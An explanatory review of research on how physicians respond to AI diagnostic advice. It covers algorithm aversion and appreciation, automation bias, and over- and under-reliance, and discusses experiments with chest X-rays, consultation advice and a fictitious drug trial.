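# How Physicians Respond to AI Advice: Algorithm Aversion, Algorithm Appreciation and Recurring Patterns of Interaction

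## What counts as a physician's response to AI advice

In medicine, AI advice is a diagnosis, classification, risk estimate or recommendation that an AI system gives a physician, who makes the final decision. Physicians receive more and more of this advice, and researchers study which advice they accept or reject, in which cases, and how they decide.

A physician early in training is examining a computed tomography (CT) scan to decide whether a patient has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The physician leans towards COPD, but the AI software indicates that the patient does not have it. "The tool tells me something else now," the physician remarks. Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues report this remark in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, from an experiment whose participants had been told beforehand that the AI was right 90 percent of the time. The physician can now re-examine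 the scan, switch to the AI's answer, or keep the initial diagnosis.

The initial judgment is the physician's conclusion before seeing the advice, and the final decision is the conclusion afterwards. Advice is confirming if it agrees with the initial judgment and conflicting if it disagrees, as in the COPD case.

### How the advice reaches the physician

Much of the advice that researchers have studied comes from software that classifies images. Goh, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, tested one such system in Singapore. It marks suspicious regions of the mammogram with a heatmap and gives a risk score between 0 and 100 percent. Someone has to pick a cutoff to turn the score into a "yes" or a "no", and the radiologists in Singapore received several cutoffs. Other hospitals use image software as a second reader alongside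 the radiologist, or let it sort the queue so that urgent scans come up first. When the AI sorts the queue, it influences what the physician looks at before the physician forms an initial judgment.

Risk scores and alerts draw on the patient's record. One example in the January 2026 guidance on decision-support software from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, is a program that estimates a patient's chance of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant. A score like this can stay in the record until someone opens it, whereas an alert interrupts the clinician. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors electronic records for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and warns the clinician. A physician who gets such a warning may not have considered sepsis, in which case there is no initial judgment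 for the advice to confirm or contradict.

A physician who consults a language model types in a question or a case history and reads a written answer, often with a list of possible diagnoses. Task-specific diagnostic software is validated for one narrow use, whereas general-purpose language models vary in reliability across clinical contexts, according to *Artificial intelligence in otolaryngology*, a 2026 review. A physician therefore cannot rely on a single accuracy figure for every question. Fluent, assured sentences may also convey more confidence than the answer deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly.

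Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 88 concerned diagnostic interpretation and only 26 concerned treatment decisions. Much of the evidence on how physicians respond to AI advice comes from people reading images.

### Attitude, trust, consultation and reliance

A physician's "response to AI" can mean at least four things, and researchers have often measured one while drawing conclusions about another.

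An attitude is a general view of AI in medicine, not a response to a particular system or about a particular patient. For example, *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a 2026 survey of acute-care clinicians in which 54 percent of 57 respondents saw AI as "helpful but supplementary".

Trust is narrower. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their output, defines trust, following the automation researchers Lee and See, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it, and the answers vary with the question. In the acute-care survey, 75 percent of clinicians trusted AI for stable ward patients and 44 percent for critically ill patients in intensive care. In a Saudi survey of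 201 physicians, *Understanding Physician Attitudes Toward AI in Clinical Decision-Making*, 82.1 percent trusted AI recommendations, and 63.7 percent thought AI would always need human oversight. These two answers are compatible, since a physician can trust a recommendation and still want someone to check it, but they don't show what the same physician would do with a recommendation that looked wrong.

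Consultation is whether and when the physician looks at the advice. In the COPD experiment, the advice appeared on the screen next to the scan, but five of the 47 novices in the main group reported not having seen it when it was right, and three when it was wrong. Final diagnoses alone would have led researchers to count some of these physicians as rejecting advice they never read. Jussupow and colleagues excluded those readings. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026), eleven radiologists who use AI daily described a more deliberate routine with chest X-ray software. They usually read the film, formed a view, consulted the AI and then rechecked. "If it flags something I didn't see, I'll recheck that spot," one said. Rechecking is a response to the advice even when the diagnosis stays the same.

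Reliance is behaviour in which the physician lets the advice settle the decision. Researchers who study it also have to choose what to record. A radiologist who reads a lung scan reports how many nodules (small spots) are present, how likely they are to be cancer and what follow-up the patient needs. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* describes an experiment that tracked changes in all three and, separately, the radiologists' confidence in each. After seeing the advice, a radiologist might keep the same nodule count but schedule the next scan sooner, or change none of the three answers but become more confident in them.

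Trust and reliance are only loosely related. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, note that a person may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, and may rely on a system they distrust because they have no alternative. Nobody knows how large the gap between trust and reliance is among clinicians. Strong and colleagues found 57 studies that measured trust, of which 41 used self-report and only 17 used observed behaviour. The measures differed too much to show even whether stated trust tends to exceed actual reliance or fall short of it. Surveys of trust are therefore weak evidence about what physicians do with a given piece of advice.

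### Four combinations of right and wrong

Whether a physician should rely on the advice depends on whether the physician's own judgment and the advice are correct. This table, similar to one by Jussupow and colleagues, shows the four possibilities for a yes-or-no diagnosis.

| | Initial judgment is right | Initial judgment is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI advice is right** | The advice confirms. The physician should keep the judgment. | The advice conflicts. The physician should switch. |
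| **AI advice is wrong** | The advice conflicts. The physician should keep the judgment and discard the advice. | The advice confirms the error. The physician should look again, but nothing prompts it. |

The case for giving physicians AI advice rests on the two conflict cells, where the physician and the AI could correct each other. In a 2024 joint statement, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, five radiology societies note that recent studies cast doubt on whether this happens as reliably as people had hoped.

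Jussupow and colleagues cite accuracy of about 80 percent for physicians in practice and 90 percent for comparable AI systems. If physicians and AI made mistakes independently, the four cells would divide 100 cases as follows: both right in 72, only the AI right in 18, only the physician right in 8, and neither right in 2. Their mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a faint lesion is hard for both to detect, so both are probably wrong in more than 2 cases. In the COPD experiment, the researchers deliberately made half of the advice wrong. Among the 44 novices who saw wrong advice, 36 had started with the right diagnosis and 8 with the wrong one, and the advice confirmed the mistake of those 8.

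The same arithmetic shows why agreement is a poor sign of reliance. A physician who never looked at the AI's advice would still give the AI's answer in 74 of the 100 cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own, so only the other 26 cases count. Similarly, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) treats reliance as unknowable when the first judgment matches the advice.

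In the conflict cells, a physician who abandons a correct diagnosis for the AI's incorrect one has over-relied, meaning they followed wrong advice. A physician who keeps an incorrect diagnosis despite correct advice has under-relied, meaning they rejected advice that was right. Researchers disagree on how to label the cell where both the physician and the AI are wrong, and Raees and Papangelis compare three schemes in use. The oldest counts an uncorrected error there as over-reliance. A newer one gives it no label, since the physician's own judgment already pointed the same way, and a third calls it "detrimental reliance". Two teams could therefore report different rates of over-reliance from identical data.

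Automation bias, a concept from aviation research, is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. The FDA's guidance divides the errors it produces in medicine into errors of commission, in which the clinician follows incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. A radiologist who misses a fracture because the software left it unmarked makes an error of omission. The FDA adds that the bias grows in urgent situations, because the clinician lacks the time to consider other information. In a 2025 interview for *Physicians' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, a physician imagined where this could end: "I simply wouldn't check it anymore."

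Automation bias, in which a physician accepts advice without properly checking it, is one explanation of why over-reliance happens in a given case, though many writers treat the two as the same. A physician who goes back to the scan, weighs the findings, doubts the first impression and switches to the AI's wrong answer has also over-relied, despite checking. A record of only the initial judgment and the final decision would not show whether the physician had checked.

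### Why the physician cannot tell which cell a case is in

The table sorts cases into four cells by the correct diagnosis, which the physician is still trying to find out. When making the decision, the physician can tell only whether the AI agrees. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, describes the uncertainty over an unexpected finding: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something". The answer may come late. Goh and colleagues accepted a mammogram as cancerous only with a biopsy result, and as normal only after 24 months without a cancer diagnosis. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) considers having software designers withhold second opinions when the AI is already right, since the extra advice can do harm in those cases, but dismisses this as unrealistic because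 someone would have to know in advance whether the AI was right on each case.

A track record helps in judging whether to follow an AI's advice, but only on average, and it transfers poorly to other settings. In Singapore, the AI was right in 174 of the 319 readings where it disagreed with consultant radiologists. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, which concerns children with osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease), the radiologists were right in 76 of the 86 instances in which most of them contradicted the AI. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since five or more radiologists who agree have better grounds than one consultant alone. Still, a radiologist who learned to overrule the AI in the second setting would often be wrong to do so in the first.

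This ignorance also makes it harder to say what counts as a mistake. In the 100 cases, a physician who knows only the two accuracy rates does best by following the AI in all 26 conflicts, which raises the number of correct diagnoses from 80 to 90. It also produces 8 switches from right to wrong, all of which the table classes as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by hindsight. They compare the decision-maker with a rational one who has the same information, and speak of over-reliance only when the real person follows the AI more often than the rational one would. On that definition, the physician who followed the AI 26 times did not over-rely on it, and over-reliance is judged over a run of cases.

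The objection is a good one, but real physicians know more than two averages. They have the scan, the patient's history and some sense of how sure they are, and the useful skill is telling the 8 conflicts from the 18. US regulation relies on the same skill. The FDA exempts some decision-support software from its medical device rules on the condition, among others, that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves and need not rely primarily on it. Whether clinicians review it when they have the chance is an empirical question.

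A researcher who selects patients with a settled diagnosis and controls the AI's advice can tell, as the physician cannot, whether the physician and the AI were right in each case. The researcher can also record whether the physician changed their decision after seeing the advice. The physician's reasons are harder to observe, because two physicians may reach the same wrong diagnosis even though one never rechecked the scan and the other rechecked it twice.

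## Testing whether people discount or favour an algorithm's advice

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of forecasting what a person will do or become. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the information about the person and forms a judgment, while in statistical prediction a formula combines the information by fixed rules. Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that the formulas outperformed the experts. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites a later analysis by Grove and colleagues of 136 studies on health and behaviour, in which formulas outperformed human forecasters by 10 percent on average.

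Even so, experts often went on using their own judgment. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) suggest in *Algorithm appreciation* that Meehl's book may also contain the first scholarly mention of a psychological distrust of algorithms. Later writers offered many explanations, such as that people want perfect forecasts, or believe that a formula can't learn or take proper account of an individual. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that most of these explanations came from anecdote. The one exception they name is a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result.

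Researchers use two standard tests. In one, people choose between an algorithm and a human forecaster, often after watching them perform. In the other, people receive identical advice, but some are told it comes from an algorithm and others that it comes from a person. The term algorithm aversion came from the choice test. It covers both giving advice less weight because an algorithm produced it and abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it outperforms the alternative. The term algorithm appreciation came from the label test and means giving the same advice more weight when it is attributed to an algorithm. The algorithm in these experiments can be any evidence-based formula or rule, and often has little in common with the software that reads a CT scan.

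### Choosing a forecaster after seeing it err

Dietvorst and colleagues suspected that people forgive their own mistakes more readily than a machine's, and that this explains part of Meehl's puzzle. For example, a driver who usually shrugs off picking a slow route to work may stop using a satnav that makes the same mistake.

In their first experiment, 361 people at a university laboratory played a business school admissions officer. They read the applications of real former students, which included test scores, work experience and ratings of the interview and essay, and predicted each student's success relative to classmates, as a percentile. The researchers told participants that a statistical model, built from the records of hundreds of past students, also predicted these percentiles from the same information.

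Participants were then randomly assigned to one of four groups. The first made 15 forecasts and learned after each one how far off they had been. The second saw 15 forecasts by the model, with the true results. The third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and the fourth, a control group, skipped this stage. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten new applicants. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. The choice applied to all ten applicants, so participants could not use the model for some and their own forecasts for others.

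Four more experiments varied the set-up. The table shows the errors in the final, paid forecasts, measured in percentiles for the students and in ranks from 1 to 50 for the US states.

| Study | Participants | What they forecast | Whose forecasts they could choose | Model's average error | People's average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 361, laboratory | Students' success | Their own or the model's | 22.1 | 26.6 |
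| 2 | 206, laboratory | Students' success | Their own or the model's | 22.6 | 28.6 |
| 3a | 410, online | States' rank by airline passengers | Their own or the model's | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| 3b | 1,036, online | States' rank by airline passengers | Their own or the model's | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 354, laboratory | Students' success | Another participant's or the model's | 22.0 | 26.6 |

Everyone in Study 2 saw both forecasters. In the other four studies, people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. This happened even though most of those who saw both forecasters had seen the model outperform the human (610 of 741 across the five studies). When the researchers counted only the people who had seen the model do better, the drop was still statistically significant in Studies 1, 3b and 4, but not in Study 3a. Seeing the human forecaster err did not make people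 significantly less likely to choose the human.

The confidence ratings show the same pattern. In Study 1, the control group, who had seen neither the model's results nor their own, rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, while people who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. People had made larger errors than the model, but those who had seen only their own results rated their confidence in their own forecasts at 2.47, compared with 2.70 in the control group, a difference small enough to be chance.

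Inflated expectations may explain why participants lost confidence in the model, but not why so many preferred a worse forecaster. In Study 3b, people without experience of the task expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly, and it placed 6. They also overestimated themselves, expecting to place about 17 when people actually placed about 2. Participants who saw their own results halved the estimate of their own performance, but were still no more likely to choose the model.

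In these experiments, "aversion" means a drop in the share of people who choose the algorithm, even if most still choose it. Among participants in Study 3b who thought the model more likely than themselves to be exactly right, 63 percent bet on it if they had not seen it perform and 55 percent if they had. Dietvorst and colleagues also acknowledge that some people avoided the model without having seen it err, which their explanation does not cover. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, a later review, lists the harsher reaction to an algorithm's error as only one of five mechanisms. The others are a wish to keep control, a moral or emotional reaction against judgment by algorithm, a belief that certain experts know things an algorithm does not, and ignorance of why algorithms perform well.

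The wish to keep control matters in medicine because physicians who receive AI advice still make the final decision. In their follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. The original experiments offered an all-or-nothing choice, whereas a physician can accept one recommendation and amend the next. Those experiments may therefore overstate how often physicians would reject a system after seeing it err.

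### Putting two labels on the same advice

Logg, Minson and Moore instead ran six experiments in which participants made an estimate and then received advice that they believed came either from an algorithm or from people. They measured how far each participant's estimate moved towards the advice, which is called the weight of advice. Because the advice was the same under both labels, any difference in its weight had to come from participants' beliefs about the source.

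Logg and colleagues report that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This held for numerical estimates about an image, forecasts of songs' popularity and forecasts of romantic attraction, a subject on which one might expect people to trust other people more. The preference appeared both when participants saw the two sources together and when they saw only one.

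The preference for the algorithm weakened in two of the experiments. In Experiment 3, some participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and another person's, while others chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The second group showed weaker algorithm appreciation. In Experiment 4, professionals who regularly make forecasts for work relied less on the algorithm's advice than lay people did, and Logg and colleagues found that this made the professionals' forecasts less accurate.

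This result with experts is the most directly relevant to physicians, and it resembles what Arkes and colleagues found in 1986. The professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, but that does not by itself show algorithm aversion. In a label test, aversion would mean that the professionals gave the algorithm less weight than the same advice from a human. Experts who discount all advice would rely on the algorithm less than lay people do, even if they treated both sources alike. The result also may not apply to physicians looking at a scan, who, unlike professional forecasters, have direct evidence about the case.

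### Why the two results are compatible

Experiments that found people avoid algorithms differ in three ways from those that found people prefer them, and each difference helps explain why the results seem to conflict.

In the choice test, participants in the conditions that produced aversion had watched the algorithm make mistakes, whereas participants in the label test knew only where the advice was supposed to come from. The choice test's control groups had not seen these mistakes either, and they responded much like Logg's participants. In Study 3b, they rated their confidence in the model at 3.75 and in their own forecasts at 2.92. People may well start out favouring an algorithm and then lose faith in it quickly. In a footnote, Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, when it is about the effect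 of seeing one err.

The experiments also differed in the alternative to the algorithm. In most of the choice experiments it was the participant's own forecast, and people are strongly attached to their own judgment whoever the adviser is. *Advice taking in medical decision making* (Kostopoulou, 2026) calls this egocentric discounting and describes it as one of the most consistent findings in research on advice. Both teams saw signs of it. Logg's participants showed less algorithm appreciation when they had to give up their own estimate, and Dietvorst's participants were more likely to bet on the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecast (Study 4) than when it was their own (Study 1). Payment in Study 2 had a similar effect. Participants who earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles, an easier target, became more confident in themselves and chose the model less often,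 although their confidence in the model was about the same as in the other groups.

Finally, the choice test makes people take all of one forecaster's answers or none, whereas the label test lets them move part of the way. Suppose someone moves a fifth of the way towards a colleague's estimate and a third of the way towards the same estimate from an algorithm. The label test would count this as algorithm appreciation. But the person still gives most of the weight to their own estimate, and might well choose it over the algorithm's if they had to stake money on one of the two. The choice test would then count them as averse.

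A physician's situation resembles both tests, so neither result can be applied to it directly. Physicians who use a system for months see it make mistakes, as Dietvorst's participants did, and the alternative is usually their own judgment. But they can also take the advice into account without adopting it outright, as Logg's participants could.

### Patients and the source of medical advice

Much of the medical evidence for algorithm aversion concerns patients. Dietvorst and colleagues cite *Do Patients Trust Computers?* (Promberger and Baron, 2006), among other studies, as evidence that people give more weight to human input than to an algorithm's. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed that people believe an algorithm is less able than a human to take account of what is particular to them, which they called uniqueness neglect.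 *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) describes this explanation and reviews later developments.

Patients mind AI less when it assists a physician than when it acts alone, but findings differ on how much less. Longoni and colleagues found that people accepted a physician supported by AI about as readily as a physician alone. Some later experiments with written scenarios had similar results, but in others patients thought less of a physician's competence, empathy or trustworthiness once they learned that AI had been involved. Advice from AI alone still fares worse than advice from a human clinician. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, a survey experiment, people judged health advice more credible and more worth following when researchers attributed it to a licensed nurse rather than to AI. However, the more sceptical people were of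 medical authority, the more competent they thought the AI nurse and the less competent the human one.

None of this is evidence about physicians. Uniqueness neglect is a patient's worry about being treated as an average case, and a physician who consults software about someone else is not the one being treated. A physician can also examine the scan, while most patients have to trust the diagnosis. Patients' attitudes could still influence physicians indirectly. Shaffer and colleagues found in 2013 that people judge a professional more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human, which gives a physician a reason to be discreet about using AI, or to avoid it, even when its advice is good.

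### Physicians reading chest X-rays

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) ran a label test with physicians. They emailed staff and residents at hospitals in the United States and Canada and recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Internal and emergency physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them than radiologists. Each physician reviewed eight cases online. Each case included a chest X-ray, a short clinical history, and advice in the form of findings and a diagnosis. Physicians could enlarge and adjust the X-ray in a medical image viewer.

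Human experts had written all of the advice, but some physicians read that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the rest that it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. The researchers described both as performing on a par with experts in the field, so that physicians would have no stated reason to think one more accurate. Each physician saw only one label, because the researchers feared that people who saw both would deliberately adjust their ratings to fit their views on AI.

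The study also varied the quality of the advice. Each physician received correct advice on six of the eight cases and wrong advice on two, in a random arrangement. The wrong advice included plausible findings to support it, and six other radiologists checked that it was believable.

Physicians then rated on seven-point scales how far they agreed with the advice, how useful it was, how much they trusted its source and whether they would consult it again. Gaube and colleagues averaged these answers into a rating of quality. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point higher when they believed a human had written it. Among physicians in internal and emergency medicine, the difference was about a fifth of a point, which could have been chance. Radiologists were also better at noticing bad advice, marking it down by a full point, compared with 0.4 points among the other physicians.

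The radiologists seem averse to algorithms in their ratings but not in their diagnoses. Neither group's accuracy differed significantly between advice labelled as AI and advice labelled as human. Both groups were much more accurate with correct advice than with wrong advice, by 40 percentage points for the radiologists and 38 for the other physicians.

The researchers asked physicians whether they agreed with the suggested diagnosis, with or without a slight modification, and if not, what they would diagnose instead. They counted a response as accurate if the physician agreed with a correct suggestion or disagreed with a wrong one, even if the physician's own diagnosis was also wrong. This made the scoring more lenient when the advice was wrong. A physician who ignored the advice should therefore have scored at least as well on those cases as on the rest, so the gap of about 40 points is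 good evidence that the advice swayed physicians.

Each physician received wrong advice on two cases. Among the radiologists, 28 percent rejected it both times and another 28 percent accepted it both times. Among the other physicians, 17 percent rejected it both times and 42 percent accepted it both times. Including those who accepted it once, radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62 percent. Some of the physicians who accepted both wrong diagnoses had done well on the cases with correct advice. None of the characteristics that the researchers measured, including years of practice and attitude to AI, significantly predicted who would accept wrong advice, although two cases per person are weak evidence of anyone's susceptibility.

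Gaube and colleagues suggest several reasons why radiologists rated advice lower when it was labelled as coming from AI, yet followed it as often as advice labelled as coming from a human. The half-point difference in ratings may be too small to change a diagnosis, or the ratings may not reflect what the radiologists really thought, perhaps because some gave the answer they considered proper. The researchers also suspect anchoring, in which a person who sees a suggested answer early looks mainly for evidence that fits it. Physicians in this experiment saw the advice alongside the X-ray, before forming a view, whereas physicians who consult a colleague have usually looked at the case themselves first. Anchoring would have the same effect under either label, even if physicians thought poorly of the source.

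The label had no statistically significant effect on accuracy, but going by the standard errors, the radiologists' data are compatible with anything from no effect to a twofold change in the odds of a correct diagnosis. The sample was also young, with 72 percent of the physicians between 25 and 34, and they did the cases in an online study advertised as taking 10 to 15 minutes, with no patient waiting. Physicians may rely on advice more in those conditions than they would at work.

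### Internal medicine faculty and consultation advice

A newer experiment used the written advice a physician gets from consulting a specialist, rather than images. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), an October news report on Bioengineer.org, describes a randomized study of internal medicine faculty, who are senior physicians who also teach. They rated consultation advice from AI as highly as advice from a human specialist, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or human.

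The finding on adoption matches the one from the chest X-rays. Ratings did not differ significantly by label, which was also true of the 2021 physicians in internal and emergency medicine, the closest comparison group. The radiologists of 2021, however, had rated AI advice lower. Physicians may discount AI mainly inside their own specialty. A radiologist reading advice about a chest X-ray is judging a supposed equal, whereas an internist who requests a consultation has already decided that somebody else knows more. Another possibility is that physicians thought better of AI in 2026 than in 2021, after years of using language models. The two experiments differ in specialty, seniority, type of advice and date, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

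Researchers disagree on whether anyone has made this comparison properly. In a review published in June 2026, before the news of the faculty study, Kostopoulou wrote that nobody had yet directly compared clinicians' preference for human and algorithmic advice. Taken literally, this leaves out the X-ray experiment, in which physicians rated the same advice under both labels. The claim is easier to defend if "preference" has its usual meaning in research on advice, where participants give their own estimate first and the researcher measures how much they change it after seeing the advice. Gaube and colleagues did not ask for a first diagnosis in the X-ray experiment, so they could not measure this change.

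### What a change of label can and cannot reveal

A label test measures how physicians' responses change when the same advice is labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a person. Physicians are randomly assigned to see one label or the other, so a difference in response can be attributed to the label rather than to better wording, an easier case or a more cautious physician.

Studies without this control can easily mislead. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, psychologists and psychotherapists judged pieces of psychological advice without knowing which came from experts and which from AI, and then guessed the source. They couldn't tell the difference, yet 94 percent preferred the advice they believed came from an expert. The clinicians supplied these labels themselves and may have attributed advice to an expert because they liked it, so their preference isn't clear evidence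 of bias against AI. *Real world human LLM interactions* (2026) has a different weakness. Physicians gave answers similar scores whether or not they knew the source, but the two sets of answers were different. The answers with a known source all came from language models the physicians had used themselves, while the others were a mix of model answers and human ones. The similar scores therefore don't show that knowing the source had no effect.

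Even when labels are assigned at random, their effect depends on what people take them to mean. If the researcher gives no track record for a source, participants assume one. Someone who assumes that an algorithm predicts which songs will be popular more accurately than a stranger does has a sensible reason to give it more weight. Gaube and colleagues described both sources as equal to experts, and so came closer to measuring a reaction to AI as such. This made the test somewhat less realistic, because hospital software seldom has exactly the same accuracy as a colleague and rarely presents its advice in the same way. A physician who gets a heatmap and a percentage from a machine, but a paragraph with reasons from a colleague who will also answer questions, is responding to more than the label.

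A label test cannot show whether people were wise to follow the advice. Suppose three groups of physicians each receive ten recommendations, nine right and one wrong. The first group accepts all ten, the second rejects all ten, and the third rejects only the wrong one. If each group behaves the same way under both labels, the test finds no label effect in any of them, even though only the third group judges every recommendation correctly. A difference between the labels would be just as hard to evaluate. Physicians who accept fewer recommendations from "the AI" are making a mistake if the ones they reject are right, but are protecting their patients if those recommendations are wrong.

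The X-ray experiment revealed more because the researchers had planted wrong advice and could count how often physicians accepted it. But they had not recorded what the radiologists thought before reading the advice, so they could not tell a radiologist who gave up a correct diagnosis from one who would have missed it without the advice.

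## What the labels "averse" and "appreciative" leave out

Dietvorst and colleagues studied "algorithm aversion" as people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err. The term's meaning has since widened because other researchers found reluctance to use algorithms in people who had seen no errors. Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2020), in *Why Are We Averse Towards Algorithms?*, reviewed 84 experiments from 29 publications and called the findings inconclusive, since some papers reported the opposite effect. They define aversion as a biased assessment of an algorithm, shown in people's behaviour and attitudes towards it compared with a human.

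Applying this definition to a physician who rejects AI advice assumes that the physician's attitudes match the behaviour, that the rejection is biased rather than reasonable, and that the physician would more readily accept the same advice from a human. It also assumes that the physician rejected the advice because of their opinion of the algorithm and not for another reason, such as fear of a lawsuit. There is evidence that none of these assumptions can be taken for granted.

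### Physicians' attitudes and what they did

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would learn from experience that an AI was wrong, and whether those who thought well of AI would be misled more. They recruited physicians through an online survey platform and analysed responses from 223 of them across two experiments. Each physician imagined treating a fictitious rare disease, "Lyndsay syndrome", with a drug still under development. An AI had labelled each patient as having high or low sensitivity to the drug. The physician saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 with each label, decided whether to give each one the drug, and learned immediately whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because both groups responded to the drug in the same way.

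In Experiment 1, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The researchers took the difference, 50 points, as the drug's true effectiveness. In Experiment 2, with 118 other physicians, 70 percent recovered whether or not they got the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. After the last patient, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group on a scale from 0 to 100.

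| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Physicians' rating of effectiveness | True effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1 | Lowly sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2 | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2 | Lowly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Physicians followed the labels in both experiments, both in choosing whom to treat and in rating the drug. The rating of 51 in Experiment 1 was probably right by luck, because physicians in Experiment 2 gave a similar rating, 47.2, to a drug that did nothing. Treated patients recovered at the same rate in both experiments, and only the untreated ones fared differently. Physicians seem to have paid little attention to the untreated patients, and they also had few to look at. Because they acted on the AI's label, the average physician in Experiment 1 left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive"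 patients without the drug. That was too few to show what happens without it, which could have shown that the label was wrong.

After Experiment 1, the physicians rated how reliable the AI's classification had been and filled in a standard 20-item questionnaire about their attitudes to AI in general. Vinas and colleagues had predicted that physicians with a higher opinion of AI would follow the labels more closely, but neither the reliability ratings nor positive or negative attitudes to AI made a significant difference to how unequally physicians treated the two groups. The physicians rated the AI's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average, although the recoveries of the 60 patients they had just seen did not support its classification.

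This does not rule out an effect of attitudes. Positive attitudes showed the strongest sign of one. Chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 7 times in 100, and positive attitudes accounted for roughly 3 percent of the variation in how unequally physicians treated the groups. An experiment with 105 people can easily miss an effect of that size, and Experiment 2 did not include the attitude questions, so there was no second test. Still, the questionnaire would have been very little help to a hospital trying to identify the physicians most likely to be misled.

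Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians may also hold implicit attitudes, which guide their behaviour without their noticing and which a questionnaire would miss. Even if they do, that would not justify classifying physicians as averse or appreciative by asking them what they think.

A better defence of the physicians is that they were right to defer to the AI. They knew nothing about the disease or the drug, and probably assumed that somebody had validated the AI. Medical training also teaches people to keep to established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. They answer that deference might justify giving the drug to some patients more than others, but not the effectiveness ratings, which physicians gave after seeing every outcome. This answer is most persuasive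 for Experiment 2, where physicians rated a useless drug as moderately effective even in patients whom the AI had marked as poor candidates.

The experiments can't show whether these physicians were appreciative, because no one received the same classification from a human for comparison. In an earlier study by the same team, from 2025, internet users with no medical training were just as unable to see past a wrong classification, even though the researchers had not presented it as the work of an AI. People may simply find it hard to unlearn a category, whether or not it came from an AI.

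### How much weight the advice deserved

A physician's assessment of an algorithm's advice is biased only if it differs from the correct one, so a researcher who calls a physician averse needs to know how much weight the advice deserved. The usual evidence is that the algorithm is more accurate on average, but that is not enough when the physician and the algorithm are good at different cases.

*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compares three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. The algorithms were competitive with the radiologists overall, but the radiologists outperformed all eight on nearly 30 percent of the patients, whom the algorithms could not usefully tell apart. For two other conditions, at least two of the three radiologists outperformed the algorithms on a sizeable minority of patients, though not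 on average. A radiologist who overruled the algorithm only on patients like these would improve diagnosis, but would seem to be resisting a good algorithm if judged only by the number of recommendations rejected.

Radiologists may not know which patients these are, as there is evidence that they often misjudge how much to rely on AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a paper on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, summarises a 2023 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz. They gave professional radiologists AI-predicted probabilities, such as that of pneumonia, and compared the radiologists' revised beliefs with what correct probabilistic reasoning would have produced. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which the researchers call automation neglect, and ignored the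 overlap between the AI's information and their own.

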